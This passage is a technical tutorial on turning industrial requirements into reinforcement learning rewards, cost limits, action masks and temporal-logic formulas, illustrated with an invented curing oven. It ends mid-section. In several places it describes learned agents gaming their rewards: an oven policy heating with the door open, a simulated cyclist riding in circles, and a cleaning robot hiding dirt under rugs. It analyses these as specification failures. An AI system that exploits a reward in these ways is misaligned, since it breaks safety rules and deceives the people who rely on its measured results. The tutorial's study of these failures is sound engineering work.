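# Turning industrial specifications into rewards for reinforcement learning

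## Industrial requirements and how a reinforcement learner is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical reward. Engineers have tried it on furnaces, chemical reactors, cooling plants and factory logistics, usually to improve on control rules set by hand.

Before any training begins, engineers, safety officers and customers write the requirements for such a plant for other people to read. Examples are finishing an order by Friday, keeping the pressure below a set value and not wearing out the pump. A human operator fills the gaps in these requirements from experience, but a learning program is not given them at all. Training adjusts the program to increase one number, so a requirement that does not affect this number has no influence on what the program learns,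 unless another part of the system enforces it. Somebody therefore has to turn the requirements into rewards, limits and permitted actions.

### Kinds of requirement

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan et al., 2020), a study of simulated factories by LMU Munich and Siemens, defines a system's specification as its full set of requirements. Functional requirements state what the system must accomplish, such as producing all ordered items within a time frame. Non-functional requirements govern how it does so: it should finish early if it can, avoid operations that damage or wear down machines, and cope with unexpected events and human intervention. Safety requirements are those whose violation could injure people or wreck equipment. Most are non-functional, but they warrant a separate name because plants enforce them with separate equipment and under separate standards.

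Requirements also differ in strictness. The system must never break a hard constraint, while violations of a soft constraint should be rare or small. In the simulated factory, the soft constraints are to use only the right type of machine, keep to the marked paths and avoid collisions. The hard constraint is to freeze when an emergency signal is on. An agent gains nothing by breaking the soft constraints, since the wrong machine leaves an item unaltered and a blocked agent stays where it is. But a reward for speed gives the agent a reason to ignore the emergency signal, because doing so lets it finish sooner.

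Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give a formula that covers both degrees of strictness. If x_t is the state of the plant at step t, and X_t is the set of acceptable states, the constraint is

P[x_t ∈ X_t] ≥ 1 − δ_t

where δ_t is the probability of violation that the engineers will tolerate. Setting δ_t to zero makes the constraint hard, and a small positive value makes it soft.

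Limits on actions are easier to guarantee than limits on the plant's state. Software can check every action before sending it to the equipment, so it can always enforce a limit on actions. Enforcing a limit on the plant's future state depends on a prediction, which may be wrong. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane used a learned controller to run cooling plants at two sites. The team could guarantee the limits on actions, but could guarantee the limits on temperatures and flows only if its prediction model was correct.

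### A curing oven as an example

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A factory bakes coated parts in an electric oven, and its engineers have written five requirements.

| Requirement | Kind | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 180 °C within 10 minutes | Functional | Soft: a late batch costs money |
| Stay within 5 degrees of 180 °C for 20 minutes | Functional | Soft: the factory can tolerate a few failed batches |
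| Never exceed 200 °C | Safety | Hard |
| Stop heating while the door is open | Safety | Hard |
| Use little energy | Non-functional | No fixed limit; less is better |

The two safety rules pose different problems. The door rule restricts an action, so a simple check can enforce it by blocking power whenever the door switch reads "open". The 200 °C rule restricts the state of the oven, which is harder to enforce because hot elements and walls keep releasing heat after the power goes off. If the controller reacts only when the reading reaches 200 °C, it is too late to keep the oven within the limit.

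### The layers of plant control

A learned controller usually shares a plant with existing equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, covers this equipment and describes the controller as the part of a system concerned with "maintaining conformance with specifications". In the basic control loop, a sensor measures some physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor changes the process.

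Most loops of this type use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the setpoint minus the measured value, the controller's output is

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·(de/dt)

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the constants K_p, K_i and K_d, called gains, for each loop. In the oven, e is the gap between 180 °C and the thermometer reading, and u is the heater power. A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, typically runs the loop along with timers, counters and on/off logic.

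Supervisory controllers sit above these local loops, collecting data from many of them and sending each one its setpoint. According to NIST, loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

Interlocks work alongside this hierarchy. They are fixed protective functions that stop or limit equipment regardless of the controller's commands. In chemical plants and refineries, safety instrumented systems use sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that these systems are often independent of the ordinary control system, so a failure in the control system does not disable them. The oven would have a temperature switch that cuts the power somewhat below 200 °C, to allow for stored heat, and a door contact that breaks the heater circuit when the door opens.

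Reinforcement learning usually acts at the supervisory layer. In Luo and colleagues' work on cooling plants, the agent recommended setpoints, such as the chilled water temperature, and the existing controllers tracked them. When no action available to the agent was safe, it handed control back to the older rule-based program (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Bloor and colleagues favour this arrangement where engineers understand the plant well, with proven local controllers keeping the process stable while the agent optimises for economic goals. They see a stronger case for learning the control law directly from data when the process is poorly understood.

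*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, lists controller gains and direct actuator demands as alternatives to having an agent choose setpoints. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and Burtenshaw (2026) let an agent discover good operating parameters and then pass them to an ordinary tuned PID controller. At a lower level of control, *Smart Manufacturing* (2025) trains an agent to control the heating power in one zone of a steel furnace, which runs between 1,140 and 1,275 °C. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2025) cover uses further from the machinery, such as production scheduling, inventory and maintenance planning. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) found that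 tests on physical process equipment were still sparse and tended to involve PID tuning or small systems such as laboratory water tanks.

The choice of layer determines how much of the specification the agent has to learn. An agent that sets heater power directly must learn to hold 180 °C, whereas an agent that picks setpoints can leave this to the PID loop. The lower layers then become part of the agent's environment, as in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), where an agent adjusts the parameters of a fixed chemical recipe and its PID controllers. Even an untrained agent performs acceptably in this setup, because the recipe already contains most of the engineers' knowledge.

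Government guidance is more cautious about learned control at any layer. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies advise operators to limit active AI control that has no human in the loop.

### How training works

The standard mathematical description of the learner's task is the Markov decision process. It has five parts, which the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues illustrate:

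- The state is what the agent observes: 50 measurements of temperatures, flows and equipment status, recorded every five minutes.
- The action is what it can choose: 12 values, including setpoints and commands to switch equipment on or off.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each next state after an action. Here it depends on the machinery, the weather, the building's demand for cooling and the existing control system, which can alter an unsafe action before it reaches the equipment.
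- The reward is the number given after each step: the energy used in those five minutes, with a minus sign.
- The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Control engineers often write the same problem with costs to minimise, as Bloor and colleagues do. Only the sign changes.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for predicting what happens next. In the oven, a thermometer reading alone is not enough, because a batch at 180 °C may have been curing for one minute or for nineteen, and the requirement treats those situations differently. Engineers have to add a timer to the state so that the agent can tell when the batch is done.

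A policy is the rule that picks an action from the state. For the oven it might be "full power below 170 °C, then taper off", though a trained policy is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards:

G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

Suppose the oven's agent earns 1 point for every minute within 5 degrees of 180 °C and loses 0.1 points per kilowatt-hour. With γ = 1, a good batch that spends 20 minutes in this band and uses 12 kWh has a return of 20 − 1.2 = 18.8. If an operator opens the door halfway through, a policy that stops heating might lose four minutes in the band and get a return of 14.8. A policy that keeps heating might stay in the band for all 20 minutes, use 2 kWh more and get a return of 18.6. Training on this reward favours the policy that breaks the safety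 rule, because the reward has no term for the door.

The discount factor can distort a specification too. It determines how the controller weighs present rewards against future ones, yet a plant's requirements don't specify it. With one-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a point earned half an hour from now counts for about 0.74 of a point earned now. With γ = 0.9 it counts for about 0.04, so saving electricity now can outweigh finishing the cure. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead period instead of discounting, partly because facility managers would find it easier to understand.

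Most learning algorithms also estimate a value function, the return that the agent can expect from a given state onwards. An oven at 150 °C after five minutes has a higher value than one at 150 °C after nine and a half, since only the former is likely to meet the ten-minute deadline. An action-value function, Q(s, a), does the same for taking action a in state s. After each step, one common method moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

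r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimated values. The agent must also try actions that look worse than its current favourite, because it cannot otherwise discover that an estimate is wrong.

This trial and error is the main reason for training in a simulator. Ritz and colleagues trained their factory agents for 5,000 simulated runs. At half an hour per batch, that many runs would occupy the real oven nonstop for more than a hundred days, and the early ones would ruin parts. Simulated runs are faster and mistakes in them are harmless. Engineers can also compare several rewards in a simulator before choosing one, as the steel-furnace project did. Luo and colleagues had no simulator that was good enough, so they trained on records from the plants,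 which yielded only about 300 new samples a day.

### Four steps at which intent can be lost

Four steps connect what people want from a plant to what a trained controller does there: writing the specification, translating it into a reward, learning a controller from that reward, and transferring the controller to the plant. A fault at any step can make the controller misbehave, and the remedy depends on which step failed.

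People write a specification to state what they intend, but they can leave things out. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily recognise a violation when they saw one, but they found it very hard to list every constraint in advance because nobody had ever asked them to state the constraints so rigorously. The oven's list also has gaps. It does not specify whether 180 °C refers to the air or to the parts, or whether opening the door restarts the 20-minute clock. When a controller satisfies every written rule and the people in charge still object, the mistake was probably made in writing the specification.

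Translation turns the specification into rewards, limits and permitted actions. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulator for testing agents. In its easiest task, which is deliberately trivial, the agent chooses how many chillers to run, with no constraints and no regard for temperature. The optimal policy is to run none, which solves the task as posed but would be unacceptable to a building's owner. The oven reward without a term for the door has the same defect. Engineers can look for such faults before training by checking that a good run earns a higher return than a bad one.

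Learning a policy from a reward signal can fail even if the signal is sound. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how each possible action would affect energy use and the constrained measurements, but its predictions often did not depend on the action at all. The old rule-based controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so the network could predict well from the state alone. This made it of little use for choosing between actions. Rewriting the reward would not have helped, because the problem was a lack of variety in the data.

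Transfer takes the policy from the simulator to the plant. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) ran a learned controller on a real industrial heating network, where it operated stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had reached a real building. The review also describes an agent that, in simulation, matched the temperature control of an idealised model-based controller but used 29% more energy. Over a two-month cooling season in the actual building, the agent improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The two comparisons have different baselines,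 so they show that a policy can work after transfer but not how much its performance changed.

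## Weighted rewards, shaping terms and constraints

Engineers have four common ways to build a requirement into a learning problem. They can include it as a weighted term in the reward, add rewards for progress towards it, set a separate limit on how often the agent may violate it, or remove the actions that would violate it.

### Weighted sums

The simplest translation gives each requirement its own term, multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results:

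r = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_n·r_n

The weights set an exchange rate between the terms of the reward. The curing oven's reward gave 1 point per minute in the temperature band and subtracted 0.1 points per kilowatt-hour, so one minute in the band was worth 10 kWh. An agent trained on this reward will use 9 kWh to gain a minute but not 11. The factory's specification contains no such rate, only a requirement that the oven use little energy.

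When a safety rule enters the sum as a penalty, other terms can outweigh it. In the open-door example, the policy that kept heating scored 3.8 points more than the one that stopped, so a penalty for heating with the door open must exceed 3.8 to reverse the order. A one-off penalty of 4 would be enough for that batch. If the door stayed open longer, stopping would lose more minutes in the band, and heating would again score higher. Engineers can apply the penalty per minute or make it very large, but it remains finite, and the agent will break the rule whenever the reward it gains by doing so exceeds the penalty.

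Badly chosen weights can also make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose the engineers simplify the oven's reward so that each minute of running subtracts 1 point and a finished batch adds a bonus of 25. A full 30-minute cycle returns 25 − 30 = −5, whereas an oven that stays off returns 0, so a perfectly trained controller never switches the oven on. Without discounting, the bonus must exceed 30 for a full cycle to score higher than staying off.

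Discounting raises this threshold, because the costs come early and the bonus comes late. With a discount factor of 0.95 per minute, the costs add up to

1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95^29 = (1 − 0.95^30) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 15.7

and a bonus B at the end is worth only B × 0.95^30, or about 0.215·B. The bonus must therefore exceed about 73. A bonus of 50 looks generous without discounting, but here it gives a return of about −5 and leaves the oven off.

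The same fault occurs in a published test problem. The Industrial Benchmark is a simulation in which a controller must bring an output to its setpoint while limiting energy consumption and wear. Its standard reward subtracts only the costs of consumption and wear, which, as Gu and colleagues point out, encourages inaction. A reward based only on the squared distance from the setpoint has the opposite defect: control effort costs nothing, so the agent swings between extreme settings. Simply adding the terms failed as well, which the team attributed to their different scales, with an error cost of around 4,900 against a consumption cost of around 400. The final version divides the error by 10 before squaring it, and gives the error a weight of 1 and the other two costs weights of 0.005. Multiplied out, this is

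r = −0.005 · (2·error² + consumption + wear)

Compared with the plain sum, the new reward doubles the weight of the error and scales the whole reward down by a constant factor. Scaling it down can make training more stable without changing which policy is best.

Expressing reward terms in a common unit makes the trade-offs between them easier to judge. In the factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues describe, electricity, gas and maintenance already have prices, but temperature shortfalls and frequent starts do not. The designers left the monetary terms unchanged and weighted only the others against them, using the existing rule-based controller as a reference for realistic values. An operator can then judge whether avoiding one engine start is worth its price in the reward.

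A weight chosen for one plant may set a different trade-off in another. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, notes that the scale of energy use depends on the building and its equipment, and that performance is highly sensitive to the weights. It divides the comfort and energy terms by normalising constants so that one energy weight sets roughly the same trade-off in every building.

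Many teams find the weights by trial. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a controller for industrial air compressors whose reward combines energy cost with penalties for pressure deviations and switching. Its designers picked the weights after preliminary experiments. Manufacturers limit how many times per hour these compressors may switch on and off, and the penalty turns that limit into a trade-off against the other terms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) blends a term for upstream backlog with one for downstream congestion, using two weights that sum to 1 and that engineers can tune during training. Such tuning only makes sense if somebody compares the resulting behaviour with the specification, because rewards computed with different weights are not comparable.

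The warehouse project also bases the discount factor on how long an action affects the system. This matters on the heating network, where stored heat lets the controller exploit daily swings in electricity prices. The controller acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day, so a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce a reward one day ahead to less than 1% of its value. The designers let an automated search choose the factor and compared the candidates by undiscounted return.

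Searching for weights becomes much harder as the number of requirements grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights produced policies that met it, and many of those policies also navigated well. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and still navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations succeeded. A finer search might have found one that did, but each trial was a full training run of 3 million steps.

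### Rewards for progress

Even a correct reward can be too sparse to learn from. Suppose the oven's bonus is now 80, enough to make curing worthwhile. An agent that picks heater settings at random will almost never hold 180 °C for 20 minutes. It is charged the running costs but doesn't earn the bonus, so it learns to leave the oven off.

An obvious remedy is to reward progress, say with 1 point for every 10 degrees of warming. But if cooling carries no penalty, the agent can collect points indefinitely by heating the oven, letting it cool and heating it again. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

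Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging for lost progress. Engineers assign a score Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and add

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the plant moves from state s to state s′. Here γ must be the discount factor used in training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy whatever the potential. They also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designers know more about the particular problem. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless.)

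Adding up the extra rewards over a run shows why the theorem holds. After T steps they amount to

[γ·Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)·[γ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The term γ·Φ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term in between. Only the two ends remain:

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Suppose the oven's potential is the number of degrees above 20 °C, divided by 10. Without discounting, heating from 20 to 180 °C adds 16 points and cooling back to 20 °C subtracts 16, so the agent no longer gains anything by repeatedly heating and cooling the oven.

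If the potential at the end of a run is zero, the sum is just −Φ(s_0). All policies that begin in the same state have the same constant added to their return, and their order stays the same. The result also holds for decisions in the middle of a run. The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γ·Φ(s′) on the right, gives

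Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[(r + F) + γ·max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation with the shaped reward r + F in place of r, and Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. As Klassen notes, the same identity holds for the value of any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

The guarantee also applies when the reward is faulty. With the original bonus of 25, the shaped oven still earns 5 points more for staying off than for curing a batch. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot using a reward based on a sensor that counted cells with no visible dirt, and a shaping term that guided the robot towards the dirt. After training, the robot covered two patches of dirt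 with rugs and delivered none to the bin.

It is easy to overlook the condition that the potential must be zero at the end of a run. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that training usually breaks experience into runs of finite length, which may stop in states with any potential. Suppose the oven's run stops after 30 minutes at 180 °C and the last potential is 16 instead of zero. With a bonus of 25, curing a batch returns −5 + 16 = 11, and waiting for 20 minutes then heating for only the last ten returns 16 − 10 = 6. Both return more than leaving the oven off, although the second leaves the parts uncured. Setting the final potential to zero removes this distortion. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the same bias in tasks that have no natural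 end, where the time limit exists only because training has to stop. Controlling a plant that runs continuously is often a task of this kind.

The theorem is also no help when there is no underlying reward. Suppose the engineers drop the costs and the bonus and train on the shaping terms alone, always starting cold and setting the final potential to zero. Every policy then gets a return of exactly −Φ(s_0), which is 0 for the oven, whether it cures the parts perfectly, leaves the oven off or runs it at full power until the parts burn. Every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero, and the theorem guarantees only that this remains true after shaping. If the final potential is not zero, the agent does have something to learn, but its goal is to finish in a state with a high potential, and the theorem does not guarantee that this is what the engineers want.

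A milder version of this problem arises when the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. All runs that miss the goal have the same return, so the agent cannot use it to tell which came closest. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep non-zero final potentials. One learner explores with the distorted reward, while another learns from the same experience with the original reward and supplies the final policy.

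Shaping can speed up learning or slow it down. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial value estimates. The agent therefore starts with good estimates if the potential is close to the true value of each state. For the oven, the potential could be the expected bonus minus the penalty for the remaining minutes. If the estimates start too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a poor potential may use up the training budget even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods that revise the shaping signal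 during training. Engineers who use these methods have to check separately whether any guarantee still holds.

### Separate limits on cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps some requirements out of the reward. It adds one or more costs to the ordinary problem, each with its own limit, and the task becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C1(π) ≤ d_1, …, J_CK(π) ≤ d_K

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_Ck(π) is the expected total of cost k, and d_k is the limit on that total. Engineers no longer have to decide how many kilowatt-hours a minute in the band is worth. They set a limit on the minutes outside it.

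Most algorithms solve this problem through a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k·(J_Ck(π) − d_k)

Each λ_k is a multiplier of at least zero. For fixed multipliers, maximising L is the same as training on the reward r − Σ λ_k·c_k, which is a weighted sum again. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts the weights itself. After each round of training it measures the cost and applies

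λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls when the cost is below it. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it a learned price of constraint violation.

Suppose the oven's reward is now only −0.1 per kilowatt-hour, and the cost is the number of minutes outside the band during the 20-minute hold, with a limit of 2 minutes per batch. A full cure uses 12 kWh and so has a return of −1.2. With λ = 0 and η = 0.01, the first three updates might be:

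| Update | Minutes outside the band | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (oven left off) | 0.01 × (20 − 2) = +0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 7 (heating too late) | 0.01 × (7 − 2) = +0.05 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0 (full cure) | 0.01 × (0 − 2) = −0.02 | 0.21 |

At first only energy counts, so the agent leaves the oven off. After one update, leaving it off incurs 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 points in penalties, more than the 1.2 points for a full cure, so the agent begins to heat without needing a completion bonus.

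Such training also tends to oscillate. While the agent cures every batch, λ falls by 0.02 per update, and after eight updates it reaches 0.05. Leaving the oven idle then loses only 1 point, which is less than heating it loses. If the agent relearns fully between updates, it switches the oven off again and λ jumps by 0.18. In the long run, the agent leaves the batch cold in one round out of ten.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this behaviour from control engineering. The usual update sums past errors, like the integral term of a PID controller, and an integral term alone reacts late and overshoots. Adding proportional and derivative terms damped the oscillations and reduced violations in their simulated tasks, but in a comparison in *Saute RL* (2022), the PID version performed much like an ordinary Lagrangian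 method even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general update that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, so far tested only in simulation. Other researchers replace the single multiplier with a network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can aggravate the oscillation and penalise safe states close to dangerous ones.

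Limits can also conflict or be impossible to meet. When Roy and colleagues required their character never to touch the ground, the multiplier grew without bound and training collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that all the weights summed to 1 kept training stable. With five achievable limits, the agent satisfied all of them but never learned to reach its goal. The team solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of runs. They also applied limits only to yes-or-no events, so that each limit became a frequency, such as "on lava at most 1% of the time". This is much closer to how people write specifications than a penalty weight is.

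A multiplier that engineers fix in advance is an ordinary penalty weight. Osei deducted 2 points each time the cleaning robot covered dirt and another 2 if it ended a run with undelivered dirt. Training also included demonstrations of proper cleaning. The new policy covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches.

### Averages, probabilities and every single step

The oven leaves one batch in ten cold partly because the limit applies to the average time outside the band across batches. Nine perfect batches and one that spends all 20 minutes outside the band average exactly 2 minutes, so this policy meets the limit while using 10% less energy than curing every batch. The engineers meant to tolerate small deviations, but the limit also let the agent put all the permitted deviation into a single batch.

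Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Three of them show the main differences. Applied to the rule that the oven must never exceed 200 °C, they are:

- **Expected cost:** E[minutes above 200 °C per batch] ≤ d
- **Probability of violation:** P[any minute of the batch is above 200 °C] ≤ δ
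- **Every single step:** P[temperature ≤ 200 °C] = 1 at each minute

Only the limit on every step means the same as the plant's rule. A limit of 0.1 minutes on the expected time above 200 °C allows one batch in a hundred to spend ten minutes above that temperature. A 1% limit on the probability of overheating also allows this, and it treats ten minutes of overheating the same as one minute.

Experiments confirm that averages can hide bad runs. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, one method had a mean safety cost of 1.02 and no cost in at least 90% of its runs, but its 99th-percentile cost was 39. The paper's own method, which aims to keep every run within its safety budget, had a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99th-percentile cost of 0.

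The formula from Bloor and colleagues limits the probability of a violation at each step separately. If the oven is allowed a 1% chance of exceeding 200 °C in each minute, the chance that it does so at least once in a 30-minute batch can be as high as 30%, or about 26% if the minutes are independent. Engineers who want a 1% limit for the whole batch need to specify that limit explicitly.

Algorithms that limit expected cost can still enforce a limit on probability, because the chance of at least one unsafe minute is at most the expected number of unsafe minutes. Keeping that number below 0.01 keeps the probability below 1%. This is stricter than necessary, since a single bad batch may contain many unsafe minutes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the conversion into the cost signal and shows that discounting weakens it. With a discount factor of 0.95, overheating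 in the oven's last minute counts as only 0.23 of a minute, so the limit must be tighter to give the same protection.

None of these formulas guarantees safety during training. Stooke and colleagues observe that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which means that training can produce many unsafe policies before the final one. That is acceptable in a simulator. A finite test also cannot establish that a probability is exactly zero. Even after 300 batches without overheating, a true rate of 1% per batch would still be barely plausible.

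### Action masks

If a rule concerns actions, engineers can enforce it with an action mask instead of a penalty. The mask marks the actions that are forbidden in the current state, and software sets their probabilities to zero before the policy selects an action. Suppose the oven's policy gives "off" a probability of 0.1, "half power" 0.3 and "full power" 0.6. When the door opens, the mask removes both heating actions, so "off" gets a probability of 1. If the mask removed only "full power", "off" would rise to 0.25 and "half power" to 0.75. As long as the door switch works, the agent cannot break the rule, even at the start of training.

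Lademann and colleagues combine a mask with a weighted reward to control a heating network. Their agent chooses one of three settings for each of two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Once a heat and power unit starts, the mask forbids switching it off for three hours, or 60 decisions. The agent observes how long each unit has been running, so it can plan around this restriction. The mask is stricter than the manufacturer's requirement, which is a *mean* runtime of at least three hours, because it forbids a short run even when longer runs would keep the mean high enough. A limit on expected cost would match this requirement more closely.

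Masks have several limitations:

- They cannot express preferences. A mask can forbid full power, but it cannot make the agent use less energy when both power levels are permitted.
- They judge each action from the current state, while the harm may come later. Because of the oven's stored heat, a mask for the 200 °C rule would have to block heating some way below the limit, and working out how far below requires a model of the oven. Shields add such a model.
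- They need memory for rules about sequences of events. A minimum runtime needs a timer, and a rule such as "ventilate before reheating" needs a record of what has happened.
- They can conflict. If a heat store became too hot while a unit was still in its first three hours, one rule would require the unit to run and another would require it to stop. The heating network has a fallback that hands control to the rule-based program when the storage temperature leaves its permitted range.

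Masks also work best with a short list of actions. When an action is a continuous quantity, such as a valve position, engineers usually have to move a forbidden value to a nearby permitted one. Bista advises training the value estimates on the action the equipment carried out, because otherwise the agent attributes the result to an action that never happened.

A mask can sometimes turn a limit that holds on average into one that always holds. In the cleaning robot's environment, Osei proved that the sensor's score exceeds the number of genuine deliveries by exactly the number of times the robot conceals dirt or fails to deliver it. A mask that blocked these events after the first K would therefore ensure that deliveries never fall more than K below the score. The experiments did not include such a mask, and the proof depends on knowing every way the robot can cheat, which is realistic on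 a five-by-five grid but much less so in a factory.

### What each method needs and how it fails

The methods require different kinds of knowledge from the engineer:

| Method | What the engineer must supply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for every requirement and a discount factor | The agent breaks rules that are worth breaking, or does nothing |
| Potential-based shaping | A sound underlying reward, and a score for each state that is zero at the end of a run | It preserves faults in the reward; a non-zero final score changes the goal; a poor score slows learning |
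| Constrained process with multipliers | A measurable cost and an achievable limit for each requirement | The agent violates limits during training; multipliers oscillate; averages hide bad runs |
| Action mask | A rule that identifies forbidden actions from available measurements | It misses delayed harm, or leaves no permitted action |

For the curing oven, a combination works better than any one of these methods. Energy can stay in the reward, since using less is always better. The ten-minute deadline and the 20-minute hold suit limits on how often batches fail, because factory staff already think of them this way. Shaping can help the agent find its first successful cure. A mask can handle the door. None of the four methods suits the 200 °C rule well. A penalty lets the agent accept overheating in exchange for reward elsewhere, a limit on expected violations permits occasional overheating,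 and a mask acts in time only if somebody has already calculated how the oven will heat up and cool down.

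## Temporal logic, automata and shields

The curing oven needs a timer in its state because the temperature alone does not show whether the 20-minute hold is complete. Many other plant requirements concern deadlines or sequences of events, which a reward computed only from present readings cannot capture. Engineers can add a timer or flag for each rule, but they have to design each one by hand.

Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify how programs should behave over time. Each formula has one exact meaning, and software can check a recorded run against it. It can also turn the formula into a reward or into a component that blocks unsafe actions.

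### The oven's requirements as formulas

A formula starts from conditions that are true or false at a single moment, such as T ≤ 200, where T is the temperature in °C. Temporal operators state when the conditions must be true. The main ones are G ("always", from "globally"), F ("eventually", from "finally") and U ("until"). Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, lets engineers attach a time interval to each operator. With time in minutes, the oven's rules become:

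| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| F[0,10] G[0,20] (175 ≤ T ≤ 185) | At some moment in the first 10 minutes, a 20-minute period begins in which the temperature stays within 5 degrees of 180 °C |
| G (T ≤ 200) | The temperature never exceeds 200 °C |
| G (door open → heater off) | Whenever the door is open, the heater is off |
| (heater off) U (oven ventilated) | The heater stays off until the oven has been ventilated |

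The last row is an extra rule that shows how "until" works. The energy requirement has no formula, because "use little energy" sets no limit to check a run against.

Writing the formulas forces the engineers to make decisions. The formula in the first row combines the deadline with the hold, and the oven counts as being at temperature once it reaches 175 °C. If the engineers want the oven to reach 180 °C first, they must add a condition.

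Somebody must also connect each condition to the plant's data. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola et al., 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must come within a certain distance of an object, check that its ID is "H123" and confirm that it weighs less than 10 units. Programmers usually write separate code for each test. The paper instead allows arithmetic and data types inside the formula and uses a general-purpose solver to evaluate the tests, which leaves less hand-written code where mistakes can occur.

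### Robustness

A formula is either true or false for a given run, which gives a learner little to work with. Robustness replaces this verdict with a number: positive if the run satisfies the formula, negative if it breaks it, and larger in size the wider the margin. The rules for computing it are:

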